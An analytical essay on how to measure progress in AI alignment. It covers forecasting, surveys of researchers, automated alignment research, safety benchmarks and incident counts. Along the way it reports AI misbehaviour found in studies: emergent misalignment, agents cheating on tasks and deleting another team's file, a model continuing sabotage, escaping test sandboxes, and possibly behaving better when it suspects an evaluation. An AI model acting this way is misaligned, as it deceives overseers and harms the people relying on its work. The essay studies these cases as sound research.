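The best-known forecast of an alignment result concerns an accidental finding. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI had trained models to write insecure code to see whether the models could describe what they had learned. One model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so the team tested whether it was misaligned. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that after training on just 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o praised the Nazis and suggested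 poisoning a husband with antifreeze. It gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. The team called this emergent misalignment.

Before publishing its emergent misalignment results, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, reproduces his account along with reactions from people who insisted they had seen the result coming. The survey was a good way to deal with such claims because it recorded opinions before people could adjust them to fit the results. The team also included plausible alternatives so that the question would not reveal the real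 results.

The survey has two important limits as a test of researchers' judgement. Respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The team also asked about a finding that had already surprised its discoverers. If researchers ran a hundred experiments and surveyed their colleagues only about the strangest result, those colleagues would look like bad forecasters even if they had expected the other 99.

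People also disagreed about whether the surprise was a bad one. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta that the result was clear evidence of a huge problem in alignment that the field can't solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the field's best-known pessimists, hadn't expected the result either, but thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training a model to write bad code makes it bad in general, the model may have linked many kinds of good behaviour, and training it to be good in one respect could help with the others. Whether the failed prediction was too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on how one explains the result.

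Once people knew about the effect, it became partly predictable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a model on a particular dataset would make it misbehave in a particular way. On a test where the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right 49% and 51% of the time, and a purpose-built system was right 70% of the time. That system had an AI model read the data and rate how strongly the data would push a model towards bad behaviour, then combined the rating with how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs. On the full test, where about 22% of cases involved misbehaviour, its Brier score was 0.134, a modest improvement on the 0.172 that someone who knew that rate would have scored by answering 22% every time.

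### Human ideas against an automated search

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared experienced people's ideas directly with ideas from AI. The researchers gave teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, to fix in small models. The agents proposed training methods, tried them, saw the scores and tried again for up to 48 hours.

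The human participants were 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Anthropic reports a 20% advantage on deception. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to qualify.

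The scoring explains some of those zeros. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 60%, 50% and 40% of the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would score zero, although its ordinary average is 37.5%. The agents could see that one benchmark was lowering their score and fix the problem, but the humans submitted once and never saw a result.

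The agents also had many more attempts. Their best method was one of about 150, while the humans averaged about four ideas for each failure. If the two sets of ideas were equally good on average, with the same normal spread of scores, the best of 150 independent ideas would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. The agents' ideas built on one another, so they weren't independent, but the calculation illustrates why we can infer little from the agents' win about whose typical idea is better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

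Another part of the study gives more evidence about human judgement. The team started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores. If experienced researchers could reliably spot the best direction, their ideas should have given the agents a lead. But any lead may have been brief, because the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. Both sets of agents had also read the same published research, most of it presumably by humans. The result suggests that one more human idea added little beyond what the agents had already read.

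In an earlier Anthropic experiment, the humans could learn from their results, so the complaint about iteration does not apply. Two researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and recovered 23% of the performance lost to the weak supervision. Anthropic reports that AI agents raised this to 97% over five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the experiment involved only two people and one problem, and the agents worked for a combined 800 hours.

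Both studies used problems whose solutions a computer could score. On such problems, a researcher's sense of what will work may matter less than the ability to try many things quickly. Human judgement could still be useful on problems with no reliable score, such as controlling a system more capable than its overseers, but nobody has shown that it is better there, where researchers get less feedback to learn from.

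### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. The Persuasion Tournament's participants and the expert panel all expected too little progress. Even the AI Digest's respondents, who expected very fast progress, were well below the outcome on two of five benchmarks and well above it on only one. These cases aren't independent, because a few advances, such as models that reason at length before answering, raised many scores at once. They also don't justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast, since people who had just seen o3's result on FrontierMath guessed too high.

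The pattern is weaker outside benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern, and developers and machine-learning experts expected AI to speed up work that the 2025 trial found it slowed down. The same person can underestimate a model's benchmark scores and overestimate how much it will help in practice.

Forecasts about alignment have been wrong in both directions. Jan Leike's memo of early 2025 was too pessimistic about the models that followed. Emergent misalignment was a kind of bad behaviour that few people had thought to look for. There are too few cases to say which kind of error is more common.

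Underestimating AI's capabilities affects researchers' opinions about alignment mainly by making them think they have more time than they do. If they expect AGI too late, they may wrongly say that the field is on track, even if they judge the research itself perfectly. But faster progress in AI may also bring a solution sooner by speeding up alignment research, as the automated researchers did on problems with a clear score. Researchers' record of underestimating progress on benchmarks is a reason to distrust their dates for AGI, but it doesn't show whether they are too hopeful about alignment research itself.

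The Persuasion Tournament provides the only direct test of whether more accurate near-term forecasters share a particular view of the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various existential risks and found that every correlation was close to zero. Good forecasters may still be able to judge those risks. Most of the questions weren't about AI, and the participants differed little in accuracy, which makes any link hard to detect. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

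## What can surveys show, and how could they show more?

Surveys are a good way to find out what alignment researchers believe, what they are working on and what is slowing them down, because nobody knows these things better than they do. Their poor record at forecasting doesn't make them unreliable here, since they can know all this without knowing which idea will work.

The spread of answers is often more useful than the average. In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, for example, estimates of one risk ran from 2% to 98%. Surveys can also reveal neglected problems. Each researcher sees only part of the field, so if many name the same neglected problem, a funder has reason to look into it, though their agreement doesn't prove that more work on it would succeed. If the same people answer again a year later, the organisers can see who changed their mind and ask why.

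### Rating 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find out which technical work on AI reliability and security most deserves more money. It listed 105 research areas, from interpretability and scalable oversight to conventional computer security, so it covers much more than alignment. The survey team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the publications used as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them (10%) rated at least one area.

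Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements about areas within them, each on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems and using the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

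| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
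| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The exact order of the areas means very little. The average respondent rated about five areas, so each area had fewer than three raters on average, and 29 had too few ratings to rank at all. The top area's perfect score for importance came from three people, and the area would have come third if one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree". The sixth-placed area's score is better supported, because nearly twice as many people rated it as rated any area above it.

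The respondents also rated different areas, usually their own. The ranking therefore compares weapons evaluators' opinions of weapons evaluations with interpretability researchers' opinions of interpretability, and a more enthusiastic group will push its own area up the list. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that asking everyone about their own area would spread this bias evenly, but that works only if every group is equally enthusiastic. They also found that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. This is weak evidence for funders, though O'Brien and colleagues call it strong, because most people believe in the work they have chosen to do.

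Differences between an area's scores on the two scales are more trustworthy, because largely the same people gave both scores, and their general enthusiasm for the area partly cancels out. Access control, which limits who can use a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, though from just four raters. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, scored 4.25 and 3.25 from eight. These raters evidently thought $10 million over two years was too little for such problems. The mechanistic understanding of how language models reason appears on the survey's lists of both the most promising areas and the important but difficult ones. Its tractability score was 3.5, although everything on the list of most promising areas is described as scoring at least 4.

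Respondents could also describe obstacles in their own words. Five of the 31 people who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities said the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. A comment can be useful even if only one person makes it. For example, another respondent noted that researchers can test for an ability they already suspect but may miss one that nobody has thought of.

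### Why a tractability rating is a prediction

A tractability rating is a forecast of what would happen if someone funded a research area. To check it, a funder would have to spend about $10 million on the area, wait two years and decide whether the advances were "significant". The survey includes no test for what counts as significant. However, respondents suggested which indicators would best show progress in each area, and a follow-up could turn their suggestions into tests.

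There is little reason to assume that these forecasts are accurate, since the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two ideas. Judging a whole area may be easier, but nobody has shown that it is. Funders who support only the highly rated areas will never learn whether the others would have done just as well. They could test the ratings by also giving some grants to areas that scored poorly.

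Importance ratings are predictions too, and even harder to check, because someone would first have to solve the area's main problems.

### Six ways to improve a survey

Each of the following changes reduces one kind of error and leaves another.

| Change | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the sampling frame | Readers can't tell whom the organisers left out | People on the list may decline because of their opinions |
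| Question a fixed panel | Arrivals and departures change the result when nobody has changed their mind | Panellists drop out, and repeated questions may influence them |
| Randomise the wording | A result may depend on one phrasing | The comparison doesn't show which phrasing is best |
| Ask about research speed and the date of AGI separately | One answer combines two opinions | A respondent's two dates may depend on each other |
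| Ask resolvable questions and score the answers | Confident people look as reliable as accurate ones | Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones |
| Report results by subgroup | An average hides groups that disagree | Small groups give unreliable figures |

A panel also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers say alignment is on track one year, and 50 out of 100 say so the next. If the organisers drew a new sample each time, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Now suppose they asked the same 100 people both years, and 14 switched to "on track" while four switched away from it. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

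Randomised wording is harder to use in a small field. AI Impacts could divide thousands of respondents into groups, but AE Studio had only about 125. If it had given each half of them a different version of a yes-or-no question, the results would have had to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. A survey of that size should probably test only its most important question this way.

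Asking separately when AGI will arrive and when alignment will be solved can also mislead. Some respondents may expect AI systems to do most of the remaining alignment research, so that a solution would arrive at about the same time as AGI, whenever that is. Median forecasts of 2035 for AGI and 2036 for a solution therefore don't necessarily mean that the field is heading for failure. It is better to ask how likely alignment research is to be ready if AGI arrives in 2030, and how likely if it arrives in 2040. Comparing the answers shows how much difference the respondent thinks ten more years would make.

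Berg and colleagues analyzed AE Studio's data and report that stricter rules about whom to include made no statistically significant difference to their main findings. This offers some reassurance that the findings weren't produced by hobbyists. They also report that men and women disagreed about whether alignment research requires an engineering-style background, but the sample had only about a dozen women, so a few different answers could have changed that result.

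### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Organisers can also learn more from a survey by asking respondents to predict one another's answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than respondents expected. Suppose 45% of respondents answer yes, but the average prediction across all respondents was that only 30% would. The method picks yes, even though most respondents answered no.

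This can work when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Most people who are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and many of them expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no", the correct answer, the surprisingly popular one.

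Prelec and colleagues model this with two possible worlds. Say that 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. The majority says yes either way, so a simple vote can't settle the question. Respondents know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their average prediction falls somewhere between the two. If a is the share who say yes in the real world, b is the share who would in the other world, and w is the average weight that respondents give to the real one:

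average prediction = w × a + (1 − w) × b

actual share − average prediction = (1 − w) × (a − b)

As long as some respondents have doubts, the difference is positive whenever yes answers are more common in the real world than they would be in the other possible world. If people are more likely to answer yes when yes is true, a positive difference means that yes is correct.

The method therefore assumes that an answer is more common when it is true than when it is false, and that respondents have a reasonable idea of how others would answer in each case. It also assumes that they report their predictions honestly. Weighting votes by confidence cannot replace this method, because two questions can produce identical votes and confidence levels but have opposite correct answers.

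Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions with known answers, about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted that answers would be split fairly evenly.

The artworks are the closest parallel to alignment research. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but their majority vote did so only 10% of the time. All of them knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for every person. A majority vote of alignment researchers could be misleading in the same way if they have all read the same few arguments.

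AE Studio asked respondents for their own views and for their estimates of the community's view. The "surprisingly popular" method needs those estimates as percentages, but respondents gave them on a five-point scale, so the data can show at most whether an answer was more popular than predicted, not by how much. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought that the community did, so "no AGI by early 2029" was both the popular answer and the surprisingly popular one.

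An answer's unexpected popularity is poor evidence that it is right. Respondents may have overestimated how many colleagues expected AGI soon because those colleagues talked about it more. The "surprisingly popular" method would treat this misjudgement as a sign of hidden knowledge. If researchers keep their optimism to themselves, optimism will also be more popular than respondents predict, whether or not the facts justify it.

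Questions about the future are also difficult because possibly nobody has the information that would show whether alignment research will succeed in time, whereas somebody already knows the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can give only the best answer the available evidence supports. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, tried it on the winners of 256 American football games. They later published a *Corrigendum* because a coding error had affected the accuracy figures for their most knowledgeable participants. Even a clear success with football would be weak evidence that the method works for alignment, because fans see hundreds of results every year and nobody has yet seen an attempt to align a superintelligence.

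### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys record disagreements but don't usually give people a chance to resolve them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on a forum and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

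At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

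Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. Both groups also thought that AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They disagreed more about what would happen next and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. A survey covering only the years to 2100 would have missed most of this agreement.

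The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The table gives the median answers for some of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
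| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

An event is most informative if it is fairly likely and would change someone's estimate a lot. For each group, the most informative event was a change of mind by people it already trusted. News that alignment was solved in theory would have cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% without affecting the typical sceptic. Sceptics would have responded more to AI doing something dangerous. The finding about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown was one of the best at bringing the groups together, but on average it would have narrowed a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to 21.5. The leading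 companies' AI agents have since come closer to being able to do this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation but not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Arithmetic explains some of this stubbornness. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

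One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* saw the sceptics' resistance as strong evidence against the concerned group. If a long, complicated argument can't persuade people chosen for their good forecasts, the reader argued, it probably isn't good enough. Another reader suggested that the concerned group needed such arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could simply point out that nothing like this had ever happened. The first reader's point would be stronger if superforecasters had earned their reputation on similar questions. But the average question in one large tournament was open for only 214 days, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament.

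The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It does show that more discussion may not produce agreement. Academics who have taken part in other adversarial collaborations report mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

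### A model questionnaire

The six questions below would make a short annual survey. The organisers would publish the rule they used to choose the panel, send the questions to the same people each year, and break down the results by the answers to question 1. A random half of the panel would answer a different form of question 3, giving the probability of AGI by 2030, 2040 and 2060 instead of naming years. Question 5 is an example of a resolvable question, and the organisers would need at least 20 like it to score anyone fairly. The survey would use the 2026 summit survey's definition of AGI, based on 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

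1. What share of your working time over the past year did you spend on alignment research, in which area, and for what kind of employer?
2. What most held up your own research this year, and which problem outside your area most needs more people?
3. By what year do you think there is a 10% chance of AGI? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?
4. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030. How likely is it that developers will by then have methods that reliably prevent it from knowingly working against their intentions? How likely is it if AGI arrives at the end of 2040 instead?
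5. How likely is it that, by 31 December 2027, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI will have stated publicly that it used debate between AI systems to train a model it has released?
6. What percentage of the people answering this survey will give a probability of 50% or more for 2030 in question 4?

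## Can test scores and incident records measure progress instead?

Companies and independent testers publish scores on safety benchmarks, several groups keep records of AI agents misbehaving, and one nonprofit grades AI companies twice a year. These measures add to the evidence from researchers' opinions, but they mostly concern how today's models and companies behave, which is only one of the three senses of progress. They also have errors, some of which also affect surveys.

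### How a benchmark produces a score

To build a safety benchmark, researchers choose a property, such as refusing harmful requests, and write scenarios that should reveal it. They run a model on each scenario and grade its behavior with a fixed rule, a check on what changed in a simulated computer, or another language model. The score is usually the share of scenarios the model passed.

Some projects combine several benchmarks into one score. HELM Safety averages five, and people commonly read the result as a measure of how safe a model is, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). A model that scores 80 on all five gets the same average as one that scores 100 on four and zero on the fifth, although few people would call them equally safe.

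The scoring rule can also reward the wrong thing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the records a model labels unsafe that really are) with recall (the share of the unsafe records that it finds):

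F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored below 0.69, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

### Safety or general ability?

A model may also do well on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. They weighted the benchmarks so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. Then they correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking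 by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
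| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are at least as closely related to capability as capability benchmarks usually are to each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. The same benchmark can even be used for both purposes. Researchers have used QuALITY to study scalable oversight, but the Persuasion Tournament used it to track AI progress in general. A company could train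 a larger model, get higher scores on safety benchmarks like these and announce an advance in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Even the Brier score has this problem when people use it to compare models. It penalises ignorance as well as poor calibration, so it correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on general-knowledge questions. A measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

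If a new model repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more, its users benefit, but the improvement isn't evidence that alignment research achieved anything or that the field is better prepared for stronger systems. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, since greater capability will probably fix the others. One weakness in their argument is that a correlation doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the companies that can afford the most capable models may also do the most safety training.

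Some later benchmarks better separate safety from general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lie under pressure and found that larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

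But a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data to compare benchmarks that had not simply tracked capability. Apart from three tests of jailbreak resistance, many had little correlation with one another, so they can't all be measuring a single property called safety.

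*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", mostly ranked the models alike, but for safety benchmarks with the same label, the correlation between rankings was often close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than if they were meant to measure the same property.

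In one widely used test of bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons carelessly, and accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues report that this is often the only bias score companies publish with a new model. They don't treat weak agreement between benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. That is fair, but if so, a claim that one model is "safer" than another means little unless it names the test.

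A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, a failed attempt counts as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models across three benchmarks. The model that scored safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. As models become more capable, these scores may get worse even if the models are no more willing to do harm.

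### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

A score also depends on which scenarios the testers chose. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

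| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario can change it by at most four percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are 3.3 points apart, a gap that a single scenario could produce if Fable usually cheated in it and Astra never did. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 62 points apart, so they must have behaved differently in at least 16 scenarios. Gray Swan's results are therefore good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats much more than Astra on tasks of this kind, but weak evidence that Astra cheats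 less than Fable.

Gray Swan also reports the uncertainty in its figures, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is better than usual practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 benchmark papers, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often people will encounter cheating in their own work, because Gray Swan wrote scenarios in which cheating was possible. The models' ranking can also change with the scenarios. On another of the tracker's benchmarks, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, Google's newest models were among the strongest.

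The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has also found that results depend on the starting situation. When AISI gave models ordinary research tasks, none sabotaged the research unprompted. When the test began with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The two models would have seemed equally safe from the first result alone.

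Comparisons of finished models reveal even less about alignment methods. OpenAI may have found a better way to train its models, removed faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating, or trained its models on situations resembling Gray Swan's. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on the exact ones but not on similar ones. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer isn't enough to identify the method either. To credit a method, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and test both.

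AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The ranking may have changed with the companies' newer models, or the two sets of tasks may elicit cheating in different ways. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the same models on both sets.

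CyberScoop reports that AISI thinks training methods explain cheating better than capability does, because the more capable models didn't cheat more. That is plausible, but five models are very few to show that no relationship exists. Correlations across so few models can change a lot when more are added. Wang and colleagues found that, among seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models.

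Gray Swan's results matter for alignment mainly if cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour elsewhere. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that it does. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. This supports the idea that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model's score on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios predicts how it will behave when more is at stake.

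### When a model suspects a test

Repeating a test on a new model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the new model may be better at recognising tests. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside Anthropic's test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

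These figures come from different tests, but combining them illustrates how much suspicion could matter. Let a be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, e its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and d its rate in the rest:

measured rate = a × e + (1 − a) × d

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, then d, the misbehaviour rate when the model doesn't suspect a test, is also 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining 4% of scenarios, and d is 3.1/4, or about 78%. The measured rate is the same in both cases. If the model suspected a test in only 29% of scenarios and the measured rate were still 3.1%, d could be at most 4.4%.

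Anthropic found suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate was higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of AI, such as those about resisting shutdown. We can't treat the difference between 29% and 96% as a trend, because different organisations ran different tests.

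A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. A careful model might routinely consider whether a situation is real and then behave the same way regardless. There is some evidence that suspicion doesn't explain Mythos 5.2's low rate in the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, but Claude Opus 5.5's sandbox rate was almost the same, at 3.3%. If suspicion were the main reason for good behaviour, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. This argument would fail if Opus 5.5 had suspicions that it didn't voice.

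Testers therefore have to look for unspoken suspicion too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. A model could be good at this but rarely mention it. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals. Without that access, a deceptive model that knows it is being tested could appear harmless until its developer released it.

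### Counting incidents

Incidents in real use avoid part of this problem, because nobody staged them. But the number that people hear about depends on much more than how well AI systems behave:

published incidents = tasks × misbehaviour rate × share detected × share published

Suppose a company publishes records of 10 incidents one year and 20 the next, while use of its AI agents quadruples. The table shows two ways this could happen.

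| | Year 1 | Year 2 if agents improve | Year 2 if detection gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Share detected | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Share of detected incidents published | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 10 | 20 | 20 |

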